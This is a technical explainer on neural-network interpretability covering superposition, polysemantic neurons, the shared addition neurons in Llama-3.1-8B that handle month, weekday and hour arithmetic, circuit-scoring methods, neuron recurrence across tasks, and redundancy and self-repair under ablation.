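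A network can pack fewer features into the same number of neurons when it has to compute them than when it only stores them. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Adler and Shavit (2024) showing that, for certain families of sparse Boolean tasks, a fixed-depth network that can be trained or built to compute any task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

A counting argument shows roughly why. Suppose we want to compute a million ANDs, each of two inputs chosen from a million. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so it takes about 39 bits to specify each AND and 39 million to specify them all. The weights have to store those bits. If the inputs arrive on *n* shared dimensions in a code fixed in advance, and the network has two *n*-by-*n* tables of 16-bit weights, it can hold 32*n*² bits. So *n* must be at least about 1,100.

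Storing the answers can take far fewer neurons. If only one AND is true at a time, we can give each one a different set of 11 neurons out of 23, because there are about 1.35 million such sets. The lower bound for computation still allows a lot of sharing, since 1,100 is much less than a million. But because computing the answers can take many more neurons than storing them, we can't estimate how many features an MLP layer computes from how many its activity could represent.

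### Polysemantic neurons with capacity to spare

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Lecomte and colleagues show that features can end up on the same neuron even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own.

Before training, the weights are random, so each feature affects some neurons slightly more than others. Some training pressures, such as a penalty on total activity, favour representing a feature with few active neurons. They strengthen the feature's largest weight and shrink the rest, until one neuron represents the feature. If two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron, that neuron will end up representing both.

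This happens more often than one might expect, for the same reason that people in a small group often share a birthday. If *n* features each settle on one of *m* neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1) / 2m

If each of 100 features is independently assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features will share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused. The probability that every feature gets its own neuron is below 1%. The network would need 4,950 neurons to bring the expected number of shared pairs down to one.

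Training can undo some collisions. If both features raise the neuron's activation, later layers can't tell them apart, and training on the resulting errors tends to separate them. If one raises it and the other lowers it, a later ReLU can separate them by sign, as in the one-dimensional example. This arrangement causes few errors as long as the features rarely occur together, so there is little pressure to change it.

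Accident and packing are hard to tell apart by looking at one neuron, because both put unrelated concepts together. But if the network packed concepts together because it was short of neurons, adding more should let it represent more features, or the same ones with less interference. If the sharing was accidental, much of the network's capacity was already unused, so adding neurons would reduce collisions but might not improve performance.

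A rotation can also produce polysemantic neurons without any shortage of neurons. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so we can read either feature without picking up the other. Half the sum of the two activations gives the first feature, and half the difference gives the second. Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions for this reason. A definition based on individual neurons would count these two features as superposed even though their directions don't overlap.

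Rotation is a less natural explanation for the hidden neurons of a plain ReLU layer, whose activations can't be negative. If two features correspond to perpendicular patterns of nonnegative activations, they can't share a neuron, because each shared neuron would add a positive amount to their dot product. This doesn't rule out rotation entirely, since a feature could also lower a neuron's activation from a higher baseline. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so rotation is a real possibility in most recent language models.

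### Generalization that looks like mixing

Some concepts that share a neuron may only seem unrelated, a possibility we have ignored so far. As an example of a neuron that responds to disparate concepts, Adler and colleagues mention one in CLIP, a model trained on images and text, that responds to pictures of spiders and the written name "Spider-Man". Most people would see the connection at once, but other connections may be harder to see. A reader's comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who hadn't studied thermodynamics might see the inputs that activate it as an arbitrary mixture.

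Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, believes that most apparent polysemanticity is of this kind. He argued this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything* (2026). The essay compares two explanations that Cammarata helped to propose. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated things on the same neuron because they seldom occur together, whereas under generalization it groups similar things because the same response suits them all.

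Cammarata's best-known example is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he and other researchers presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK, in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

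These further examples are better evidence than the cat and the car, because it is easy to find something that two pictures have in common. They test whether the V shape also predicts how the neuron responds to pictures of other things. The neuron might still respond much more strongly to cats and cars than to any other V, in which case the shape would explain only part of its activity. *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that the essay was revised on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

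Cammarata claims that Inception v1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose that dogs, cars and other objects can share. If later layers use the pose in the same way for a dog and for a car, these neurons would be good examples of reuse.

#### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Other examples depend on a looser connection, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. A neuron begins with one pattern and adds related ones, which may lead to further patterns related to them. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The first two share letters and the last two share a meaning, but "iy" has no obvious direct connection to "do it yourself".

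Whether this neuron has one function depends partly on what counts as one function. Its history explains why the patterns share it, so this isn't a random collision. But a neuron that helps complete a word after "iy" may not help after "do it yourself". Generalization in Cammarata's sense can therefore explain why concepts share a neuron, but it doesn't establish that the model reuses the neuron for all of them.

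A third, more persuasive example comes from a large language model, in which Cammarata found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some web addresses in Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and on some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". The inputs had seemed unrelated because he couldn't read them as well as the model could.

#### How many neurons have one main job?

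Cammarata also estimated how common such neurons are. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

He also returned to GPT-2 XL, a much older model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted only 1.7% of them. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. The estimate comes from a random sample of 500 neurons, so the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, and how the neurons were judged matters far more.

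For that reason, we can't treat the change from 1.7% to 90% as a measure of progress. The two numbers describe different models, and Mowshowitz points out that they aren't directly comparable. Even within GPT-2 XL, having one main meaning is a weaker requirement than having an explanation that accurately predicts when the neuron fires. A neuron with 80% of its strong activations on colours and 20% on legal citations has one main meaning, but it is still polysemantic, and removing it could damage the model's handling of citations.

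Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts researchers can be sure they have found everything a neuron does. As Hindustan Times reports his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A correct description of each neuron would not reveal what the combination does. The same is true of the four-neuron code, in which no neuron represents anything alone.

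The audit also needs a control, because even random directions can seem to have themes, and a capable AI tool should be better than a person at finding them. One could mix strong examples from two unrelated neurons, present them as if they came from one neuron, and ask the same tools to describe it. The 90% figure would be strong evidence against widespread packing on individual neurons if the tools nearly always noticed the mixture, but little evidence if they often reported one main job.

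Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and leaves the details of the language-model audits to a technical companion paper. His examples show that some famous evidence for arbitrary mixing was weaker than it seemed, but they don't rule out feature packing, which clearly occurs in the small trained networks of Adler and colleagues.

### Dividing one neuron's activity

A neuron with several uses may be easier to understand if we can study each use separately. We can try to divide its activity by how strongly it fires, what kind of input activates it, or which earlier components activate it.

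A neuron's activation strength can indicate which concept is present. Suppose a neuron activates at 2 on Korean text and 6 on citations. A later neuron that computes ReLU(a − 4) gets 0 on Korean text and 2 on citations, so it detects only citations. The combination ReLU(a) − 3 × ReLU(a − 4) gives 2 on Korean text and 0 on citations, so it detects only Korean. Later layers can therefore separate the two features even though the neuron writes in the same direction for both.

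This works only if each concept stays within its own range. If a passage of Korean raised the activation to 5, both readers would respond. If both concepts were present and their effects added up to 8, the Korean reader would give −4. It is therefore risky to assume that each range has its own meaning just because the examples in it look different. Weak activations may be a separate use of the neuron, or they may be interference that later layers ignore.

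The 20 examples that activate the neuron most strongly would all be citations, even if it fired on Korean text ten times as often. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that existing methods, which explain a neuron in a single pass, work poorly on neurons that respond to several concepts, and proposes using a system of several AI agents instead.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can divide the activity by type of input. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies SAEs to the early layers of the image model that contains the cat-and-car neuron, and finds that they split some polysemantic neurons into features that are closer to having a single meaning. In a language model, a transcoder similarly found three groups among the activations of the "red" and "transparent" neuron.

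We can't tell from a successful split which account is correct. Even if a neuron only detects V shapes, an SAE could divide its activity into a cat feature and a car feature, because cats and cars differ in many other ways that activate other neurons. To show that the uses are separate in the model, we need to look at how the neuron's activity arises and what it affects.

The earlier components provide some of that information. The residual stream is the sum of everything written so far, so its dot product with a neuron's read vector is also a sum, with one term for each earlier component (if we hold the rescaling before the block fixed). Suppose the read vector is (1, 1), and one attention head writes (3, 0) on text about finance while another writes (0, 3) on text about rivers. The neuron's input is 3 in both cases, but removing the first head affects only the response to finance.

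We could test whether the same edge and shape detectors drive the cat-and-car neuron on both kinds of picture. The V-shape account predicts that they mostly do. If ear and whisker detectors drove it on cats, and headlight and bumper detectors drove it on cars, a common shape would be a much less plausible explanation.

A neuron can still serve a single function when different earlier components activate it. The "pr" neuron presumably relies on different earlier components to recognise "pr" in English, Base64 and Bengali. If the same later components respond in all three cases, the neuron is performing the same function in each.

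Gated neurons make this kind of division harder because their activation is a product, σ(g)u. Suppose one earlier component supplies a gate value g for which σ(g) = 2, and another supplies u = 3. The activation is 6, but removing either component reduces it to zero if σ(0) = 0, so there is no obvious way to divide the 6 between them.

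## Do different tasks use the same neurons?

At least one small group of neurons does the same work in several tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help the model answer "6+8=". They also help it work out which month is six months after August, which day is three days after Friday, and what time it will be four hours after 18:00. These tasks all involve addition. Researchers who compare less similar tasks find little overlap between the neurons that matter to each, although their methods for identifying those neurons are noisy.

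### How Llama adds six months to August

Feucht and colleagues concluded that Llama finds the month six months after August by first adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converting 14 to February. Llama gets every month question right when the answer falls within the same calendar year, but only 55% right when it falls later. Language models represent months and weekdays as points around a circle, so Llama could instead move six steps around the circle from August, but then passing from December to January would be no harder than any other step.

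They began by looking for the part of the residual stream that carries the answer. For each task, they optimised 8 or 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional stream so that copying only the components along those directions from one prompt to another would transfer the answer. Copying from "one month after July" into "three months after January", for example, should make the model answer "August". At the output of layer 18, this worked for 85% to 98% of test pairs, depending on the task. Just before that layer's MLP block, the researchers could still swap the starting month without changing the number of months to add. Just after the block, this mostly failed, which suggests that the block combines the month and the number.

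They then gave each of the block's 14,336 neurons a score for how much of its write vector **v** lies along the learned directions, which form the columns of **R**:

ω = ‖**R**ᵀ**v**‖ / ‖**v**‖

A neuron that writes only along those directions scores 1, while a random write vector would score about √(16/4096), or 0.06. The researchers set the threshold at 0.4 by eye from the distribution of scores. This gave 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Apart from one neuron on the hours list, every neuron on the three shorter lists was also among the 28, even though the procedure had learned the directions separately for each task. But the score depends only on the direction a neuron writes in, so a neuron that never activated could appear on all four lists. The lists alone therefore don't show reuse.

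#### Sums as angles

The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with period 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. Neurons with the same period T write mainly into the same plane of the residual stream, where the angle 360° × n/T encodes the sum n, ignoring full turns.

| Period | Angle for a sum of 14 | Angle between neighbouring sums |
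|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 288° | 72° |
| 10 | 144° | 36° |
| 20 | 252° | 18° |
| 50 | 100.8° | 7.2° |
| 100 | 50.4° | 3.6° |

With a period of 100, the angle distinguishes every sum below 100, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart. Short periods separate neighbouring sums clearly. When the researchers removed only the two neurons with period 2, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14.

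A single neuron can't write an arbitrary angle, because its write vector is fixed, but a group can. Suppose one neuron's write vector is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). With activations of −0.81 and 0.59, their outputs sum to (−0.81, 0.59), which points at 144°, the angle for 14 with period 10. Llama does this with more neurons, including six for period 5.

The neurons also have to combine two inputs. They are gated, so each multiplies the results from two read vectors. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on questions about hours, one read vector responds mainly to the starting time and the other mainly to the number of hours to add. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the multiplication helps to combine the two. It is well suited to this, since

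cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a layer that multiplies functions of two numbers can therefore produce functions of their sum.

For "six months after August", attention first brings information about "six" and "August" to the last token of the prompt. In layer 18, the addition neurons treat August as 8 and together write the angles for 14. Later layers convert 14 to February, though Feucht and colleagues did not study how. The circle of months becomes reliably detectable at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

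The numbering is less straightforward for days of the week. The model's behaviour fits Monday = 5 better than Monday = 1. Friday is then 9, so three days after Friday is 12, and subtracting 7 gives 5, or Monday. In another experiment, the researchers got the most consistent results with Saturday = 0. The two schemes are compatible if the model mostly uses the last digit, since Saturday is 10 in the first. But Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

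#### Moving a sum from one task to another

If months and plain addition use the same representation of a sum, a sum from one task should work in the other. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the part of the residual stream that lies along the directions for both tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should make the model answer "February", since 14 is two months past December. Across months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it answered ordinary questions correctly.

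Copying in the other direction revealed the sum that Llama had calculated for a month question. After the researchers copied from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, Llama tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 remained distinct, although both correspond to September. Even when Llama had answered a month question incorrectly, copying revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so many of its errors seem to come from converting the sum to a month.

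The researchers also learned directions for the angles from addition alone and used them to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked on average, but they had to make the angles' signal ten times stronger than normal. It largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

#### Removing the 28 neurons

Copying shows that the tasks can use the same sum, and ablation shows how much they depend on these neurons to produce it. The table gives accuracy for additions of up to one full cycle (7 days, 12 months or 24 hours) and for plain sums of numbers up to 100.

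| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in layer 18 | With their activations reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy by 42 to 71 percentage points, while removing the other 14,308 neurons in the layer lowered it by 2 to 13. Removing 28 random neurons is therefore unlikely to do comparable damage, although removing 28 neurons with similarly large activations would be a stricter control. Removing the original 28 also lowered accuracy on reworded questions, from 95.2% to 50.0% with one alternative wording for weekdays.

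Reversing the activations was worse than removing them. Reversal rotates each group's contribution by 180°, so with period 10 the neurons write the angle for 9 when the last digit should be 4. The direction of their output therefore matters, as expected if later layers read it as a sum.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found further evidence in three published transcoders, which weren't trained specifically on arithmetic but had features that copied these neurons. Ablating the contributions of the copies reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as ablating the neurons themselves. This shows that another way of describing the layer leads to much the same units, but the researchers started from the published list of 28 neurons, so they didn't discover them independently.

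#### Is this reuse?

The addition neurons come much closer to reuse than the weekday neurons that appear in several SNMF features. We know what the addition neurons contribute, that performance on each task drops without them, and that later layers can use a sum from one task in another. Network B, where one neuron affected both Korean text and citations, would fail the last test because the neuron's output that helps with Korean text would not help with citations.

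As with the weekday neurons, the evidence is stronger for the group than for its members, because Feucht and colleagues removed all 28 neurons together and, in a separate test, the two with period 2. Not all of the 28 matter for every task. The neurons that fell below the threshold for months and weekdays have longer periods, and the two with the longest period matter only for plain addition, which has the largest sums.

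The answer also depends on what we count as a different task. Llama could be described as reusing neurons across tasks with hours, months and weekdays, or as having dedicated addition neurons, since these are all addition problems. Both descriptions fit, as they did for a "day" neuron that serves Monday and Tuesday. But it wasn't obvious in advance that Llama would treat August as 8. The model also does poorly when asked explicitly for (a + b) mod 12, so it doesn't handle every version of the same calculation equally well.

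The experiments cover one model and only questions that add forwards, so more tests are needed to show how far the reuse extends. Questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months are there between July and September?" might use the same neurons or different ones. The ablations don't show whether the neurons help with anything besides addition. Nobody has traced how later layers turn 14 into "14" or "February", so we don't know whether the same later neurons respond in both cases.

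### Tracing a behaviour to individual neurons

Feucht and colleagues could focus on one layer because their earlier tests had pointed to it. For most behaviours, researchers have to search the whole model, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Testing them one at a time would require a separate run for each, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's importance instead and select the neurons with the highest estimates as the circuit for that behaviour.

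Arora and colleagues developed a way to do this and tested it on subject–verb agreement. They used pairs of prompts such as "The secretary near the cars" and "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "has" and "have". They measured the difference between the logits of the two verbs.

The simplest estimate of a neuron's effect multiplies the change in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which is how fast the outcome changes when the activation changes slightly. If the activation rises by 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. This estimate can be wrong when the outcome doesn't change in a straight line with the activation. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Moving the activation from 0 to 2 raises the outcome by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

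Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example, the average gradient is 0.5, which gives the correct effect of 1. In practice, the average is still an approximation, and each point requires another backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients). Arora and colleagues used ten points.

Their preferred method, relevance patching (RelP), needs only one. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. For instance, if an activation function turns 4 into 3, RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.75. It also treats the attention weights and the rescaling of the stream as constants. For gated neurons, it splits the credit by convention, halving the gradient to each of the two numbers the neuron multiplies. If 2 × 3 gives an activation of 6, the usual calculation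 credits each number with 6, or 12 in total, while RelP credits each with 3.

Because the scores are estimates, the researchers checked their circuits by intervening on the original model. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the others to their average activations. If m is the average difference between the verbs' logits, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

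Faithfulness is 0.95 if the difference is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated, and 3.8 with only the circuit kept. They also ablated the circuit and kept everything else, which should remove the preference for the correct verb.

They chose circuits using 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types, and tested them on 40 other pairs. When they used integrated gradients to score units, they needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features to reach the same faithfulness. With RelP, the gap closed, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. So part of SAE features' apparent advantage came from the scoring method. The SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit, which neuron circuits don't need.

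Arora and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finds the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

These results show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour over a set of similar prompts, but not whether the same neurons matter on each prompt or whether other tasks also depend on them.

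### Do the same neurons matter on every example?

Li and Subramani investigated both questions using six tasks and five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying which of two people receives an object, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering an easy and a hard set of science questions. Li and Subramani scored units on 1,000 examples per task with both RelP and a version of integrated gradients. The circuit for each example was the highest-scoring 10% of units.

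They then measured Reuse@P, the average share of an example's circuit made up of units that appear in at least P% of the examples' circuits. Suppose three examples have the circuits {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Only unit 1 appears in at least half of them, and it makes up half of each circuit, so Reuse@50% is 50%. Despite its name, Reuse@P measures recurrence across examples of one task. A neuron could recur on every addition problem and have no other use. It could also take part in several features without recurring on any of the tasks.

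| Units | Median Reuse@50%, integrated gradients | Median Reuse@50%, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Few neurons recurred, but those that did were important. Removing the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons, and the difference was about half of normal accuracy.

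#### Whole blocks recur because there are so few of them

The high recurrence of whole components is weak evidence about any particular task, because Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks and each example's circuit contained at least 20 of them on average. Any two circuits of that size share at least 14 blocks, whatever the tasks are.

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits were specific to a task by removing the units that recurred in at least half of the task's examples and measuring the drop in accuracy. They then subtracted from this drop the average drop on the same task when they removed the other five tasks' circuits. The table shows this difference, the specificity gap, in percentage points, averaged over the tasks.

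| Model | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

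Neuron circuits were clearly more specific in every model. Setting neurons to their average activations instead of zero raised the average gaps to 36.1 and 30.7 points. The main exception was identifying who receives an object, where removing the task's own neuron circuit did not affect accuracy.

Neurons that are specific to one task can still affect others, however. In Gemma 2 2B, removing another task's neurons reduced accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions by 26% to 31% of its normal level. Some of that loss may be general damage from removing many neurons at once, and some may come from a few neurons that several tasks need.

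#### Can a small shared group escape notice?

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The index was close to zero for nearly every pair of neuron circuits. The exception was the pair for the two science tasks, which come from the same benchmark.

This doesn't conflict with the evidence from arithmetic, because only one of the six tasks was about addition. Even so, two circuits could share a group as small as the 28 addition neurons and still have a low Jaccard index. If two circuits of 1,000 neurons had exactly those 28 in common, their index would be 28/1,972, or 0.014. The neurons could still be essential to both tasks, as they are to sums and months. The index wouldn't reflect this, because it counts every neuron equally, regardless of how much removing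 it affects the task.

### Why do so few neurons recur?

Recurrence may look low because the scores are unreliable. When Li and Subramani compared the circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task, the average Jaccard index for neurons was only 0.16, which means that two circuits of 1,000 neurons each would share about 276. At least one method must be missing important neurons or including unimportant ones, and errors that vary from one example to the next would make recurrence look lower than it is.

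But disagreement between the methods isn't enough to explain the result. The methods also disagreed about whole components, with a Jaccard index of 0.23, yet components recurred very often under both. Each method can select much the same units from one example to the next, even if the other method selects different ones. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust the exact list of neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the true recurrence is much higher than 4%.

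The size of the circuits may matter more. The top 10% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, far more than the 200 or so that Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement in a larger model. If only a few hundred neurons account for most of the model's output on an example, the other neurons in its circuit have small scores, and chance may largely determine which of them make the top 10%. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, and neurons still recurred much less than components, but their smallest circuits, the top 1%, included over 2,000 neurons.

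The choice of comparison prompt can also make a neuron appear unused on some problems when the model does use it. For addition, Li and Subramani compared each problem with another chosen at random, and both methods multiply by the change in a neuron's activation between the two problems. If the smaller models add as Llama-3.1-8B does, a neuron that detects whether the sum is odd or even would have nearly the same activation on 47 + 63 and 20 + 34, since both sums are even, and its score would be close to zero. Two random sums are both odd or both even about half the time, so this neuron might only just reach the 50% threshold even if the model used it on every problem.

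Some of the variation is probably real, though. The science questions ask about different facts, and a neuron that helps with a question about magnets need not help with one about plants. Li and Subramani found a clearer case with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, on the task of identifying who receives an object. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples, but removing each example's own top 10% of features made the correct name far less likely. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the right name differ between examples.

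## How can redundancy be told apart from reuse?

A model can reuse one neuron for several features even when other neurons can do the same job. This redundancy can hide the reuse.

Suppose the Monday and Tuesday features both need a "day" signal, and later layers depend only on whether that signal is present. Neuron 1 supplies it on both Monday and Tuesday text, so the model reuses neuron 1 in every row of this table. The effect of removing neuron 1 depends on where neuron 2 also supplies the signal.

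| Neuron 2 also writes "day" on | Monday text without neuron 1 | Tuesday text without neuron 1 | Likely conclusion about neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Worse | Worse | It matters to both |
| Both | Unchanged | Unchanged | It is irrelevant |
| Tuesday text only | Worse | Unchanged | It is specific to Monday |

Biologists have separate words for redundancy and reuse. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* distinguishes redundancy (identical components with one function), multifunctionality (one component with several functions) and degeneracy (different components that can perform the same function). *Networked buffering* (2009) defines degeneracy more narrowly. Each component must also have other functions, and the context determines which one it performs, as when a protein's function depends on which molecules it joins. *Degeneracy and Redundancy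 in Active Inference* illustrates degeneracy with lifting a cup, which either hand can do.

Neurons that can replace one another are probably closer to being degenerate than strictly redundant. Two neurons that both write "day" can have quite different read vectors, so one may replace the other on some text but not on the rest.

### Why removing one neuron can change nothing

A single ReLU is enough to make two inputs interchangeable. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this formula for an OR gate, where x and y are each 0 or 1:

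output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Setting either x or y alone to 0 gives 1 − ReLU(0), which is still 1. The output changes to 0 only when both are set to 0. None of the three automated methods that the paper examines found both inputs of such a gate.

Estimates based on gradients also miss both inputs, because a small change to either one leaves the output at 1.

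Restoring a component can reveal an effect that removing it does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two procedures and finds that neither always works. Suppose we test restoration by starting with both inputs to a gate off and switching one back on. For an OR gate, this restores the output, while removing one input from a run with both on does nothing. An AND gate needs both inputs, so removing either one breaks the output, while restoring only one does nothing.

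*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words in a language model with a modified feed-forward layer. Ablating the unit's output changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.001 nats. But removing the direction for this distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. The layer's output clearly matters here, but removing a direction from all units at once can't show how much any one of them contributes.

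Some attention heads can also compensate for the loss of others. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing each model's five strongest induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, reduced its ability to benefit from repetition by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 Large.

### Later layers change when we damage earlier ones

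Later layers take the damaged stream as input and may respond in a way that reduces the damage, which researchers call self-repair. We have left this out so far by assuming that the remaining components carry on as before.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model with that layer's output on other prompts. A later attention layer then raised the original answer's score more than before, and some late MLP layers that had been lowering that score lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, so it had not learned to compensate from having units switched off.

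Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to that logit:

self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

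Part of the repair was a side effect of rescaling. The model divides the stream by its size before calculating the logits, so if an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. A 2% enlargement raises a logit of 15 by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, though they consider this a rough guide.

They also found small sets of neurons that had counteracted the head's effect and pushed less in that direction after the head was removed. These sets differed between prompts. In the case they examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens.

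#### Backups and counterweights

A later neuron can therefore reduce the damage in two ways. It can act as a backup, which starts producing the removed neuron's effect, or as a counterweight, which stops opposing that effect. In this example, neuron 1 adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and neuron 2 comes later.

| | Neuron 2 is a backup | Neuron 2 is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 adds, with neuron 1 present | 0 | −1 |
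| Total, with neuron 1 present | 3 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 adds, with neuron 1 removed | 1 | 0 |
| Total, with neuron 1 removed | 1 | 0 |
| Damage from removing neuron 1 | 2 | 2 |

Removing neuron 1 does the same damage with the backup as with the counterweight, and self-repair is 1 in both cases. But only the backup is redundant with neuron 1, because the counterweight never performs neuron 1's function.

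Removing both neurons doesn't immediately settle the matter either. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction between two components as the effect of removing both, minus the effects of removing each alone. If D is the damage to the logit, then

interaction = D(1, 2) − D(1) − D(2)

For the backup, this is 3 − 2 − 0 = 1. For the counterweight, it is 2 − 2 − (−1) = 1, because removing the counterweight alone improves the answer by 1. We can tell them apart by measuring neuron 2's effect before and after we remove neuron 1. The backup's effect rises from 0 to 1, while the counterweight's rises from −1 to 0.

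To find backups, Gong and colleagues rank components by how much the size of their effect grows. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". Removing the three main heads that supply the name reduced the gap between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest.

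The method ranked a backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

#### Is self-repair only the release of opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair comes mostly from counterweights that were already active. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the signal that separates true statements from false ones.

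They varied this signal in steps instead of simply deleting it. Its strength λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it takes the value for the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

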